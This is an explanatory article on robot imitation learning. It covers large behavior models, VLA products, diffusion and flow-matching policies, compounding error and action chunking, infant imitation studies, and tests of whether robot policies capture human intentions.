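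The Toyota team tested whether training on hundreds of tasks makes a policy better at a particular one. It pretrained a policy on all of its roughly 1,700 hours of data, then fine-tuned copies by training each further on demonstrations of a single task. It compared these copies with policies of the same design trained only on that task. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials and another 47,000 in simulation. In the real-world trials, each policy had 50 attempts per task under each condition, and the order was random. The evaluators did not know which policy they were testing, and an image overlay helped them put the objects back in the same starting positions.

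Overall, the fine-tuned policies did better than those trained from scratch, and needed only a third to a fifth as much task-specific data to match them. On setting a breakfast table, a task absent from the pretraining data, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations completed more of the task than one trained from scratch on all of them. Performance rose steadily as the team added pretraining data, with no sudden jump.

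The fine-tuned policies had a larger advantage under unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, they were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 after the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. The real-world tests added new objects, more clutter and different robot stations. These are useful tests of robustness, but most of the simulated changes affected only how things looked, and the correct action stayed much the same.

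Without fine-tuning, the large policy did worse than the single-task policies in three of eight comparisons on real robots and was statistically indistinguishable from them in the other five. The Toyota team suspects that the policy was hard to steer by instruction because its language component was small. A coding error had also scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. A later check in simulation suggested that the error had little effect under normal conditions and somewhat more under changed ones.

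A policy can copy even the accidental pauses in its data. Some recordings began with a short pause because the operator had made a mistake or the control software was still loading. In simulation, policies trained on those recordings had trouble starting to move. Cutting the pauses helped the single-task policies, but the large policy then started tasks it had not been told to do more often, so the team kept the pauses for pretraining and cut them only for fine-tuning in simulation.

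The Toyota team also warns that many robotics papers may be reporting statistical noise, because the effects are small and researchers usually run too few trials to detect them. A later Toyota paper by Lin, Arora and colleagues, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, still describes generalization as limited by the narrow coverage of available robot data.

### What companies claim in late 2026

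Physical Intelligence, which makes the π series of VLAs, opened its latest models to outside developers in October. Its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), describes a wheel loader with nobody in the cab filling a dump truck in Utah, and a two-armed robot smoothing parts for its own assembly after four days of work by its makers. The announcement gives no success rates for either. It describes customers still improving robots through a cloning routine in which they collect demonstrations, train, test, and use the failures to decide what to record next. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can* reports the company's claim that its π0.7 model can combine skills learned in different contexts.

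Google DeepMind divides the work between two models, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). One breaks a complex request into steps, and the other, a VLA, turns each step into movements on several kinds of robot. A 2026 update, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, handles planning while other software controls the movements, according to TechRound's *Robots That Understand the World Are Coming*. NVIDIA offers a VLA called GR00T N1.7. Toyota and Boston Dynamics have put a large behavior model on the Atlas humanoid. In a video announced by Toyota Research Institute (2025), the robot carries out a long sequence of tasks.

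Generalist says its GEN-1 system succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with 64% for its previous system, after about an hour of robot data for each new task (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The company chose the tasks itself. Its training also included reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what cloning achieves alone.

Independent comparisons of these models are scarcer. For *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks and ran two anonymous policies one after the other in the same scene. The resulting ranking of seven general-purpose policies reflects evaluators' preferences in more than 600 of these comparisons. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that RoboArena used only one type of robot and that its open format makes it hard to vary one factor at a time. The ranking is therefore poorly suited to showing why a policy failed.

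### Can GPT-6 Astra control a robot without robot training?

In September 2026, reports spread that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, could operate a robot arm with no robot-specific training. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, bases this claim on users' experiments. Those users can confirm that they did no fine-tuning themselves, but only OpenAI could confirm that Astra's training data contained no robot recordings, and it has not done so. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes the model as the best in the world at using a computer.

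In the tests that Huxiu describes, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Astra chose where the gripper should go, and conventional software calculated the joint movements. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells training data. Astra picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for a conventional control system, and cost about $5 per attempt.

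A larger test in simulation gave weaker results. The research firm Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose models write code to control a virtual humanoid, with five practice runs per task. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, came first and completed 61 of 100 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra came sixth. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in a separate experiment seven of them broke a dish they had been told was fragile.

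Astra is too slow for most robot work. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra briefly led one robot-control benchmark, ahead of π0.5, but has to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. The cloned policy in Toyota's evaluation, by contrast, issues ten commands a second. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot.

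## How do diffusion and transformer policies reproduce what people do?

The simplest way to clone a demonstrator is *regression*: the network outputs one action for each observation, and training minimizes the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. Regression can go wrong when people do the same task in different ways. In the cup example, suppose the operators who go left pass 40 cm to the left of the table's center, those who go right pass 40 cm to the right, and the two who go straight pass over the center itself. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean:

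0.60 × (−40) + 0.38 × 40 + 0.02 × 0 = −8.8 cm

The laptop is 35 cm wide, so it extends 17.5 cm to each side of the center. A robot that follows this prediction carries the cup over the keyboard, on a path that none of the operators took and that 98 of them detoured to avoid.

A policy that outputs a probability distribution doesn't have to average different routes. It can give the left-hand route 60%, the right-hand route 38% and the straight one 2%, and the robot then picks one at random according to these probabilities. Such a distribution is hard to represent when an action consists of many continuous numbers.

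### Diffusion Policy

*Diffusion Policy* (2023) adapted a technique from image generators, in which a network learns to remove random noise. Each training step takes a recorded observation o and the action a that followed it, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

noisy action = √α · a + √(1−α) · ε

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original action remains. The network takes the noisy action, the noise level and the observation as input and predicts ε. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

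To act, the robot starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly. *Optimizing Active Perception for Learning Simultaneous Viewpoint Selection and Manipulation* (2024) writes out one pass, which subtracts part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise and rescales the result:

new A = α′ · (A − γ · predicted noise + fresh noise)

The constants α′ and γ come from a fixed schedule. In the benchmarks that Cadene and colleagues ran, ten passes produced an action.

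The network still predicts an average, but only over the recorded actions that could plausibly have produced the noisy action it receives. Under heavy noise any route is plausible, so the prediction for the cup is near −8.8 cm. Once most of the noise is gone, only one route fits, and the prediction settles on it. The random starting point and the fresh noise added during denoising determine which route that is.

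### Flow matching

Flow matching simplifies the process. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, set it out as follows. Draw a recorded action a, random noise z, and a time t between 0 and 1. The point

xₜ = t·a + (1−t)·z

moves in a straight line from the noise at t = 0 to the action at t = 1, with velocity a − z. The network b learns to predict that velocity from the point, the time and the observation:

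loss = average of ‖b(xₜ, t, o) − (a − z)‖²

To act, the robot draws fresh noise and moves it in small steps in the direction that b gives, until t reaches 1.

With unlimited data, the best b is the average velocity of all the lines that pass through a point. Replacing z with (x − t·a)/(1−t) gives

b*(x, t, o) = (average of a, given that xₜ = x and the observation is o, minus x) / (1−t)

The point therefore always moves toward the average of the actions that could have put it at its current position, at a speed that would bring it to that average at t = 1.

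Suppose the noise in the cup example has a standard deviation of 40 cm. At t = 0 the point's position carries no information about the route, so every sample first moves towards −8.8 cm. A sample that starts 20 cm to the right of center drifts towards the center for roughly the first half of the process. By then the right-hand route has become the most likely explanation of its position, so it reverses direction and finishes 40 cm to the right.

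Paths along a single line cannot cross, so the samples finish in the order they started. Samples that start less than 10.1 cm to the right of center, or anywhere to the left, finish on the left-hand route, and those that start more than 12.2 cm to the right finish on the right-hand route. The 2% that start between these two points finish on a route straight over the laptop. A real policy takes about ten steps and only approximates these proportions.

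### Action tokens and ACT

Transformers can also treat actions as text. RT-1-X divides each number in an action into 256 bins, gives each bin its own token, and outputs a probability for every token. The bins at −40 cm and +40 cm have separate probabilities, so the network does not need to average the two values.

An action usually needs several tokens, one for each direction of movement and rotation. A policy that writes them in sequence, like a sentence, computes

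p(action | o) = p(a₁ | o) × p(a₂ | o, a₁) × p(a₃ | o, a₁, a₂) × …

Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so if the first places the gripper on the left, the next can set the wrist angle to match. A policy that sampled the two independently would pair a left-side position with a right-side wrist angle, or the reverse, about 46% of the time.

Representing actions as tokens makes them less precise and slower to generate. If 256 bins cover one meter, each bin is about 4 mm wide. Eight consecutive actions of seven numbers each take 56 tokens, which the network has to produce one after another.

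ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) predicts actions without tokens or repeated denoising. In training, an encoder compresses the recorded actions into a short code, and the main network reconstructs them from the observation and the code. The code can indicate left or right, so the main network doesn't have to average the two. When the robot is working, there are no recorded actions to encode, so ACT sets the code to zero and outputs a single prediction. According to Cadene and colleagues, ACT has 52 million parameters and can learn a task from as few as 50 demonstrations, but engineers have to retrain it whenever the conditions change.

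### Inside a vision-language-action model

A VLA combines a pretrained language model with one of these action generators. Loquercio describes the parts in the lecture slides *Foundation Models for BC*. One encoder converts the camera images into lists of numbers, and another does the same for the instruction. The language model processes both, and the system also receives the robot's joint positions. In some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, the language model itself outputs action tokens. In others, such as π0.5, it passes its internal features to an *action head*, a separate network that generates continuous movements. A controller then turns the output into motor commands.

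Loquercio describes the action head as the most common choice in industry. The large model can process the images and instruction once, and only the head has to run again for each denoising step. Engineers usually train the large model first on text, questions about images and general robot data, generally without the head, then add the head and fine-tune on robot data. Two open models that Cadene and colleagues support, π0 with 3.5 billion parameters and SmolVLA with 450 million, generate actions by flow matching.

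The language model gives a VLA broad knowledge about objects and words, but the VLA still learns its movements from recorded actions. Loquercio warns that VLAs often don't do what the user asks, particularly after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

### What a perfect fit contains

For tokens, the average loss splits into two parts:

average of −log π(a | o) = (entropy of the demonstrators' actions) + (divergence of π from the demonstrators' distribution)

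The entropy measures how varied the demonstrators' actions were, and training cannot change it. The divergence is zero only when π assigns every action the probability it had among the demonstrators, so the optimal policy is the conditional action distribution in the data. Perfectly trained diffusion and flow-matching policies sample from this same distribution, while a perfectly trained regression policy outputs its mean.

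Like the basic cloning objective, these losses have no term for outcomes. If the two operators who crossed the laptop had spilled coffee on it a second after the recording stopped, the data, the loss and the policy that minimizes it would all be the same. The losses also don't constrain actions in situations that nobody recorded, where the policy's behavior depends on the network's design and whatever it learned in pretraining.

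### Do trained policies really learn several routes?

*Diffusion Policy* reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks, and listed the ability to represent several ways of acting as one of the method's advantages. Pan and colleagues doubt that this ability explains the gains. They suspect that earlier comparisons used better networks for the generative policies than for the regression policies. When they used the same networks for both on 28 simulated benchmarks, flow matching beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, most of which demand high precision.

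They also looked for separate routes in situations chosen to produce them. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and can sometimes go around either side equally well. Even then, the actions sampled from a flow policy formed a single cluster on one side. The researchers then had the robot execute the average of 64 samples. Averaging would send the robot over the laptop in the cup example, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task.

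Their explanation is that observations are so detailed that the training data rarely pair two different actions with nearly the same observation. The 100 opening images of the cup would differ slightly in lighting or in the cup's position. A flexible network can fit the data by switching abruptly between left and right as those details change. If it does, even regression avoids averaging the two routes. The route would then depend on a detail that the operators may never have noticed.

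To find out what did help on the precise tasks, Pan and colleagues built a policy that uses regression twice, first to predict an action and then to refine it, with noise added during training. It performed as well as flow matching, even though it doesn't learn a distribution. When they fine-tuned π0 on all 130 tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, the two-step policy succeeded 82.2% of the time on the LIBERO-10 subset, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for plain regression. They leave open how often separate routes matter when one policy learns many tasks.

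Regression, flow matching and the two-step policy also had the same error on held-out recordings. Their success rates differed because they acted differently once the robot had strayed from situations like those in the recordings.

### How fast do small errors grow?

Covariate shift lets a clone's errors build on one another, and Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the classical estimate of the damage. Suppose the clone chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, in states that the expert visits. In the worst case its first mistake spoils every remaining step. Over a task of H steps, the expected loss is then at most

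ε × (H + (H−1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2

so it grows with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of 0.1% and 40 steps, the robot loses up to 0.82 steps on average, compared with 0.04 if each mistake spoiled only one step.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that a cloned policy need not do worse on longer tasks if it is trained with the log loss, which token policies use. They measured error over whole trajectories. If the clone departs from the expert's trajectory with probability δ, it can lose at most a fraction δ of the best possible total reward, so a longer task raises this limit only if it makes a departure more likely.

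Both results treat an action as either right or wrong. That suits words or chess moves, but Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that it fails for motor commands. Because these commands are continuous, a network may come close to the demonstrated action, sending the gripper to 20.01 cm instead of 20 cm, but it will practically never match it exactly. Rounding actions to tokens makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can then compound.

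The proven result is much worse for continuous actions. In some control problems, a learner restricted to simple policies can make an error when deployed that is at least about 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a cap. This can happen even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and any disturbance dies out by itself. H is the number of commands, so at ten commands a second, the factor is about 7 after 4 seconds and 17,000 after 20.

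The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Sending no commands would be safe in both but would imitate the experts poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore makes one of the two systems unstable, so small errors grow at every step in that system.

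The bound restricts the form of the final policy, not how it is trained, so it also applies to IRL unless the learner knows the dynamics or can practice. A robot can't work out how its own arm will respond to a slightly wrong command just from knowing what the demonstrator wanted.

A *simple* policy, in this theorem, responds smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness is the same in every state. Diffusion Policy falls outside the theorem because its randomness varies with the state. In a simulation of the hard system, it drifted less than regression, and even less when it executed several actions per observation. Sending no commands still ended up better than every learned policy, because the system settles if left alone. If the system is unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in error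 in the worst case.

### Why do action chunks help?

An *action chunk* is a short sequence of future actions that a policy predicts from one observation. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the policy uses a new observation. At 20 commands a second, a robot that executes ten actions per chunk moves for half a second at a time without using new camera images. ACT and Diffusion Policy introduced the practice in its current form, and nearly every large robot policy since has adopted it, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026).

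*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why a robot can do better when it carries out a chunk of actions before looking again. Many robots take position commands, which a fast low-level controller then tracks. If the gripper is 5 mm off course, the controller pulls it towards the next commanded position, and the displacement fades. A clone that reacts to every new image can respond wrongly to the displacement and make it larger. During a chunk it cannot react, so the error has time to shrink.

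Zhang and colleagues prove that when disturbances die out in this way and chunks are long enough, the total error is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to execute them. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot that predicts eight actions and uses only the first. For systems that don't settle by themselves, they recommend adding small random disturbances to the commands in some demonstrations and recording what the expert meant to do in the resulting states.

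To test whether the robot has to commit to a sequence of actions, Lazzati and colleagues compared chunking with a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. The table gives average success rates in simulation.

| Tasks | One action, current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
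| Square (Robomimic) | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Tool Hang (Robomimic) | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On LIBERO-90, a fixed delay did better than chunking, but on Tool Hang it recovered only half of chunking's advantage. Choosing a delay at random for each step recovered most of the remaining advantage, and the pattern was the same in three tasks on a real arm. The researchers conclude that a chunking policy works partly as an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel out. The policy learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on, and it uses all of these predictors as it works through a chunk.

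On held-out LIBERO recordings, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the operator's action better than the current observation did. In one task, the operator reaches a drawer handle and pauses before pulling. The image barely changes during the pause, so the current image alone doesn't show how long the operator has waited. A policy given an image of the approach from several steps earlier can predict when the pull begins.

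The two studies agree that it helps if a robot doesn't respond at once to a state that its own errors produced. Zhang and colleagues have the robot execute whole chunks of actions without new observations. The robot can also observe its state at every step, as it does with the delayed policies, provided that it responds late. But at 50 to 60 commands a second, Lazzati and colleagues found that delays alone could not match chunking. They suggest that this is because people correct their movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so neighboring commands belong to a single movement.

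### Worst-case rates for a 40-step task

Lazzati and colleagues also derive worst-case growth rates, which a short calculation can explain. Let d be the distance between the robot's state and the state the demonstrator would be in. Suppose that only errors in the robot's actions change d, and that each action's error is at most ε plus the value of d at the observation it was based on. With one action per observation, each step can increase d to 2d + ε. With chunks of eight, all eight actions depend on the same observation, so each chunk can increase d to 9d + 8ε.

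Over 40 steps, the first rule doubles the distance 40 times, while the second multiplies it by nine only five times. Starting from d = 0, the largest possible errors are

- one action at a time: (2⁴⁰ − 1)ε, or about 1.1 trillion ε
- chunks of eight: (9⁵ − 1)ε, or 59,048 ε

The delayed policy has the same upper bound as chunking, even though it makes a decision at each of the 40 steps. The improvement therefore comes from predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states, which have accumulated less error, not from making fewer decisions. This assumes that the policy predicts the eighth action as accurately as the first.

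These rates are poor predictors of what a working arm will do. If ε is a hundredth of a millimeter, the first allows the gripper to end up 11,000 km away. With chunks the figure is 59 cm, which is at least possible. On Can, a Robomimic task in which the robot moves a can into a bin, the policy with one action per observation still succeeded 83.7% of the time, and its successful attempts took about 116 steps. Under position control, where the arm goes roughly where the command sends it, the worst case grows far more slowly, in proportion to H² for single actions and H²/k for chunks of k. For 40 steps and chunks of eight, H² is 1,600 and H²/k is 200.

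The bounds don't predict how much a particular robot will gain from chunking either. On one group of tasks, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO succeeded in 96.7% of trials when it executed one action at a time and 97.8% when it executed chunks of ten. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that single actions did so well partly because pauses had been removed from the model's training data.

All of these results compare the robot with the demonstrator in scenes like the recorded ones, so they don't cover a case like the moved laptop.

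## What would show that a policy has captured an intention?

A policy can closely match its operators' actions in familiar scenes without having learned what they were trying to do. Checking whether it has learned this requires tests in which copying the actions and serving the purpose lead to different behavior. Developmental psychologists face the same problem with infants, who copy adults long before they can explain what they think the adults are doing.

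A learner that watches someone carry a cup of coffee around a laptop could learn three different things. It could copy the movement, swinging its arm out to the left and back. It could reproduce the outcome, moving the cup to the far side by the shortest route. Or it could pursue that outcome for the same reasons as the person, who is bringing coffee to someone and wants to avoid spilling it on the laptop. A learner that had grasped these reasons could also handle cases it had never seen. It would move an empty paper cup straight over the laptop, because there is nothing to spill. *What's Special about Human Imitation*, a comparison of people and apes, similarly distinguishes the movements and end states that an observer can see from the intentions and causes it must infer.

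### Finishing what an adult failed to do

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, separated movement from outcome by showing 18-month-olds an adult who kept failing. The adult tried to pull apart a small dumbbell, but his hand slipped off the end. He aimed a stick at a buzzer button and missed. The study used five objects, all made in the laboratory so that no child could have seen them before. The adult made three attempts with each, gave no verbal hints and showed no frustration. The child then had 20 seconds with the object.

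Forty children took part, in four groups of ten. Those who had seen only failed attempts performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, and those who had seen it succeed did so in 38. Children who saw no demonstration did so in 12, and those who watched the adult handle the objects aimlessly did so in 10. The children could copy pointless movements, since nine of the ten in the aimless-handling group did so at least once. When a child's own hands slipped off the dumbbell, the child pulled harder, and stopped once it came apart.

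In a second experiment, with 60 children, mechanical pincers made roughly the same slipping movement on the dumbbell. Of the children who watched the pincers, 10% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who watched a person. The movement alone evidently did not suggest the outcome. The children may have attributed an intention to the adult or simply seen human actions as having goals, and Meltzoff does not conclude that they were reading minds.

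A child might also work out what the objects are for without thinking about the adult. In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) tested this with 40 infants aged about 19 months. One group saw each object before and after the adult acted on it, but a screen hid the act itself.

| What the infants saw | Intended act within 20 seconds | Intended act as first action |
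|---|---|---|
| Successful act | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% |
| Start and end only | 48% | 26% |
| Aimless handling | 25% | 12% |

Infants who saw only the start and end states of the objects, and none of the adult's actions, did about as well as those who saw failed attempts. But the failed-attempt group never saw the finished result, so the two groups may have succeeded for different reasons. A second experiment partly addressed this problem. Infants who saw only the relevant parts next to each other, with neither an attempt nor a result, performed as many intended acts within the 20 seconds as those who saw failed attempts. Huang and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation, that infants learn what the objects can do. However, the first experiment had ten infants per group, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two groups are alike. The start-and-end group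 did not differ significantly from the aimless-handling group either.

### Copying an odd action

In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király examined whether infants consider why an adult chose a particular method. Their 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself, as if cold. Using her head presumably had some advantage if her hands were free, but if she was holding the blanket she had little choice, and an infant with free hands had no reason to copy her.

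The infants' behavior fitted this reasoning, and Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the woman's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when her hands were occupied. Gergely calls the proposed reasoning a *teleological stance*, in which infants relate an action to a goal and to the constraints of the situation, assuming that people act efficiently. They need not attribute any mental state. Inverse reinforcement learning has much the same elements, with the reward corresponding to the goal and the dynamics to the constraints.

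Beisert and colleagues doubt that infants reason this way. The strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket may have distracted the infants from what she did with her head. In a new condition, she wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, in which she played with the infant by kicking a ball. Her hands were still occupied when she lit the lamp, yet 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch. If infants reasoned about constraints, fewer should have copied, because they had had longer to notice that she couldn't use her hands. The researchers also tried to reduce copying by placing red smileys on the table, but this result was less convincing. 8 of 15 infants copied, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

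A third explanation is that infants copy more readily when the adult's posture matches their own. Infants lean on their hands to reach the lamp, and the woman did so only when her hands were free. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes experiments that support this explanation, but Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that those results have other explanations. Matching posture does not explain why some infants copied after the warm-up, since the woman's hands were under the blanket then too.

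The blanket changed the woman's reasons and her appearance at the same time. Moving a laptop does the same to a robot's camera image.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy steps that visibly achieve nothing. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged 3 and 4 how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, where it hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, where it reached the reward. The experiment used an opaque box and a clear box, and with the clear box anyone could see that the first step was useless.

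Among the chimpanzees that began with the opaque box, the median share of pokes that went into the useless hole fell from 59% to 6% when they were given the clear box. Among children it rose from 71% to 80%, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room. The chimpanzees would have scored higher than the children on a test that rewards dropping useless steps.

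Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) gave the behavior its name in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. They argue that children see an adult's deliberate actions as causally necessary, which would explain why the children in their experiments often kept copying despite time pressure and direct warnings. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) describe a rival explanation, that children copy faithfully to bond with the demonstrator or to avoid being left out.

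Confusion about causes is unlikely to fully explain why people copy useless actions. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects that required little causal reasoning, and found that copying increased between the ages of 5 and 8. Adults copy useless tool actions even more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. The copying doesn't require an audience either. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, most zoo visitors who watched a stranger open a transparent puzzle box copied the useless actions, even though the stranger had moved away and the visitors didn't know they were in an experiment.

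A step can be part of what someone intends even if it doesn't contribute to the physical outcome. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* gives the example of clinking glasses before drinking. A robot waiter that skipped the clink because it was inefficient would not have captured the intention behind the toast.

### Five criteria for a robot

These experiments suggest five things to look for in a robot policy. The table applies each to the cup and the laptop, and gives the expected behavior of three kinds of robot: one that copies the movement, one that reproduces the recorded outcome by the shortest route, and one that shares the operators' reasons.

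| Criterion | Test | Movement | Outcome | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It changes its means when the scene changes | The laptop now lies on the left-hand route | Left, over the keyboard | Straight | Straight |
| It drops accidental features of the demonstrations | Operators lifted the cup too high because the control arm was stiff | Lifts too high | Lifts normally | Lifts normally |
| It completes what a demonstrator failed to do | In every recording the arm stalls and leaves the cup short | Leaves it short | Leaves it short | Takes it to the far side |
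| It can tell success from failure | The coffee spills on the way | Makes no distinction | Treats it as a success | Treats it as a failure |
| It respects limits the demonstrator never mentioned | Handwritten papers cover the left and straight routes | Left, over the papers | Straight, over the papers | Right |

Only the last three of the five tests can distinguish a robot that shares the operators' reasons from one that merely gets cups across by the shortest route. Even so, a robot can pass or fail any of the five for the wrong reason.

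The moved-laptop test needs a control for the problem that Beisert and colleagues found with the blanket. Evaluators should also test a change that is just as visible but does not alter the correct route, such as a new tablecloth. A robot that fails both tests may just be bad at handling unfamiliar images.

Evaluators have to establish whether the high lift was an accident. If the operators were lifting high to avoid a cable that the camera missed, the robot should keep doing so. Evaluators can ask the operators, or give them a looser control arm and see whether they still lift as high.

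The unfinished-task test can go wrong in more ways. Evaluators would have to leave out any instruction to take the cup to the far side, because it states the goal. A policy pretrained on web images may put cups in sensible places whatever it has seen the operators do, so the comparison should include a copy trained on aimless handling, as in Meltzoff's control group. The failures should all fall on one side of the goal, because otherwise a regression policy could reach the goal by averaging them. Suppose someone aims a stick at a button 3 cm wide and 2.2 cm high, and misses its center by 3 cm to the left, then 3 cm to the right, then 3 cm above. The average of those positions is only 1 cm above the center, so a regression policy trained on the misses would hit the button.

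Whether a policy recognizes success is harder to observe, because it outputs only motor commands. Evaluators have to infer it from when the policy stops and when it tries again, as Meltzoff did with the children who kept pulling at the dumbbell. A robot that always lets go after 12 seconds will appear to recognize success if the task always takes 12 seconds.

In the last test, the papers have to lie on the robot's usual route. If they lay only in the middle of the table, where the laptop used to be, a clone would avoid them just by following that route. Repeating the test with an empty cup would show whether the robot detours because of the risk of spilling, though an unnecessary detour would be a harmless mistake.

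### Does "intention" add anything to prediction?

All five tests concern behavior, and a skeptic can object that a good enough prediction of behavior makes talk of intention redundant. Let g stand for whatever the operator might be trying to do. Then

p(a | o) = Σ p(g | o) × p(a | o, g)

where the sum runs over the possible intentions. The left-hand side, which a clone learns, already includes every intention weighted by its probability. Suppose 98% of operators are careful and never cross the laptop, while 2% are in a hurry and always do. The probability of the straight route is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 2%. A clone that has learned the 2% predicts the next operator's route exactly as well as a model that knows about the two kinds of operator.

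The skeptic is right about a sufficiently varied dataset. A policy that matched what operators would do with the laptop anywhere, the cup full or empty, and papers or coffee all over the table would pass most of the tests. It would go around the papers and deal with a spill as the operators would. But it would also fumble as often as they do, because varying the scene removes accidents of the setup, such as a laptop that never moves, without removing the operators' own mistakes.

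Robots work outside the situations in their training data. If the laptop is moved, a model that keeps intentions separate can predict that both kinds of operator will go straight, while the clone's 2% applies only to the old scene.

More data narrows this gap but can't close it by covering every case. Generalist's 500,000 hours of data would make about 106 million episodes if cut into 17-second episodes like those in DROID. Just 27 yes-or-no facts about a scene (is the cup full, is the laptop open, is anyone's hand on the table) can combine in 134 million ways. A learner doesn't need an example of every combination if it picks up the right regularity from the examples it has. The disagreement is therefore about which regularity a learner will pick up from a finite dataset when "avoid the laptop" and "start left from this table edge" fit the recordings equally well. The same ambiguity arises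 in reward inference, since a penalty on the table's center also fits those recordings.

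## Do cloned policies choose the right action when the scene or request changes?

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that a robot faces. A *nuisance change*, such as a new tablecloth or a reworded instruction, leaves the recorded movement correct. A *counterfactual change*, such as a laptop on the usual route or a request for a different object, requires another movement. The paper argues that success under nuisance changes is weak evidence that a policy can choose a different action when it has to.

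Two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, were tested on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the simulated tabletop tasks of LIBERO. Both policies came already fine-tuned on the original tasks. LIBERO-PRO divides the tasks into four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each policy made 500 attempts per group under each condition, and the table averages the success rates over the four groups.

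| Change | Type | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | Nuisance | 96% | 92% |
| New object appearance | Nuisance | 87% | 77% |
| Swapped object positions | Counterfactual | 27% | 1% |
| New request | Counterfactual | 26% | 20% |

A single robustness score hides this split because it depends on the mix of tests. π0.5 succeeded in 91% of the nuisance tests and 26% of the counterfactual ones. At those rates, it would score 85% on a benchmark with nine nuisance tests for every counterfactual test, and 33% if the proportions were reversed. Toyota's simulated robustness tests were mostly nuisance tests.

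Another reason to treat older LIBERO-PRO scores with caution is that the released code took each instruction from a file name, which still had the original wording. The policy therefore received the old request but was scored on the new one, so even a policy that followed instructions perfectly would have failed. Chen and colleagues corrected this error for all their results. They also wrote a simple program that used the corrected instruction and the position of every object. It completed 90 of 100 changed requests in the Object group, where π0.5 completed 11%, so the tasks were feasible.

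### Causal confusion

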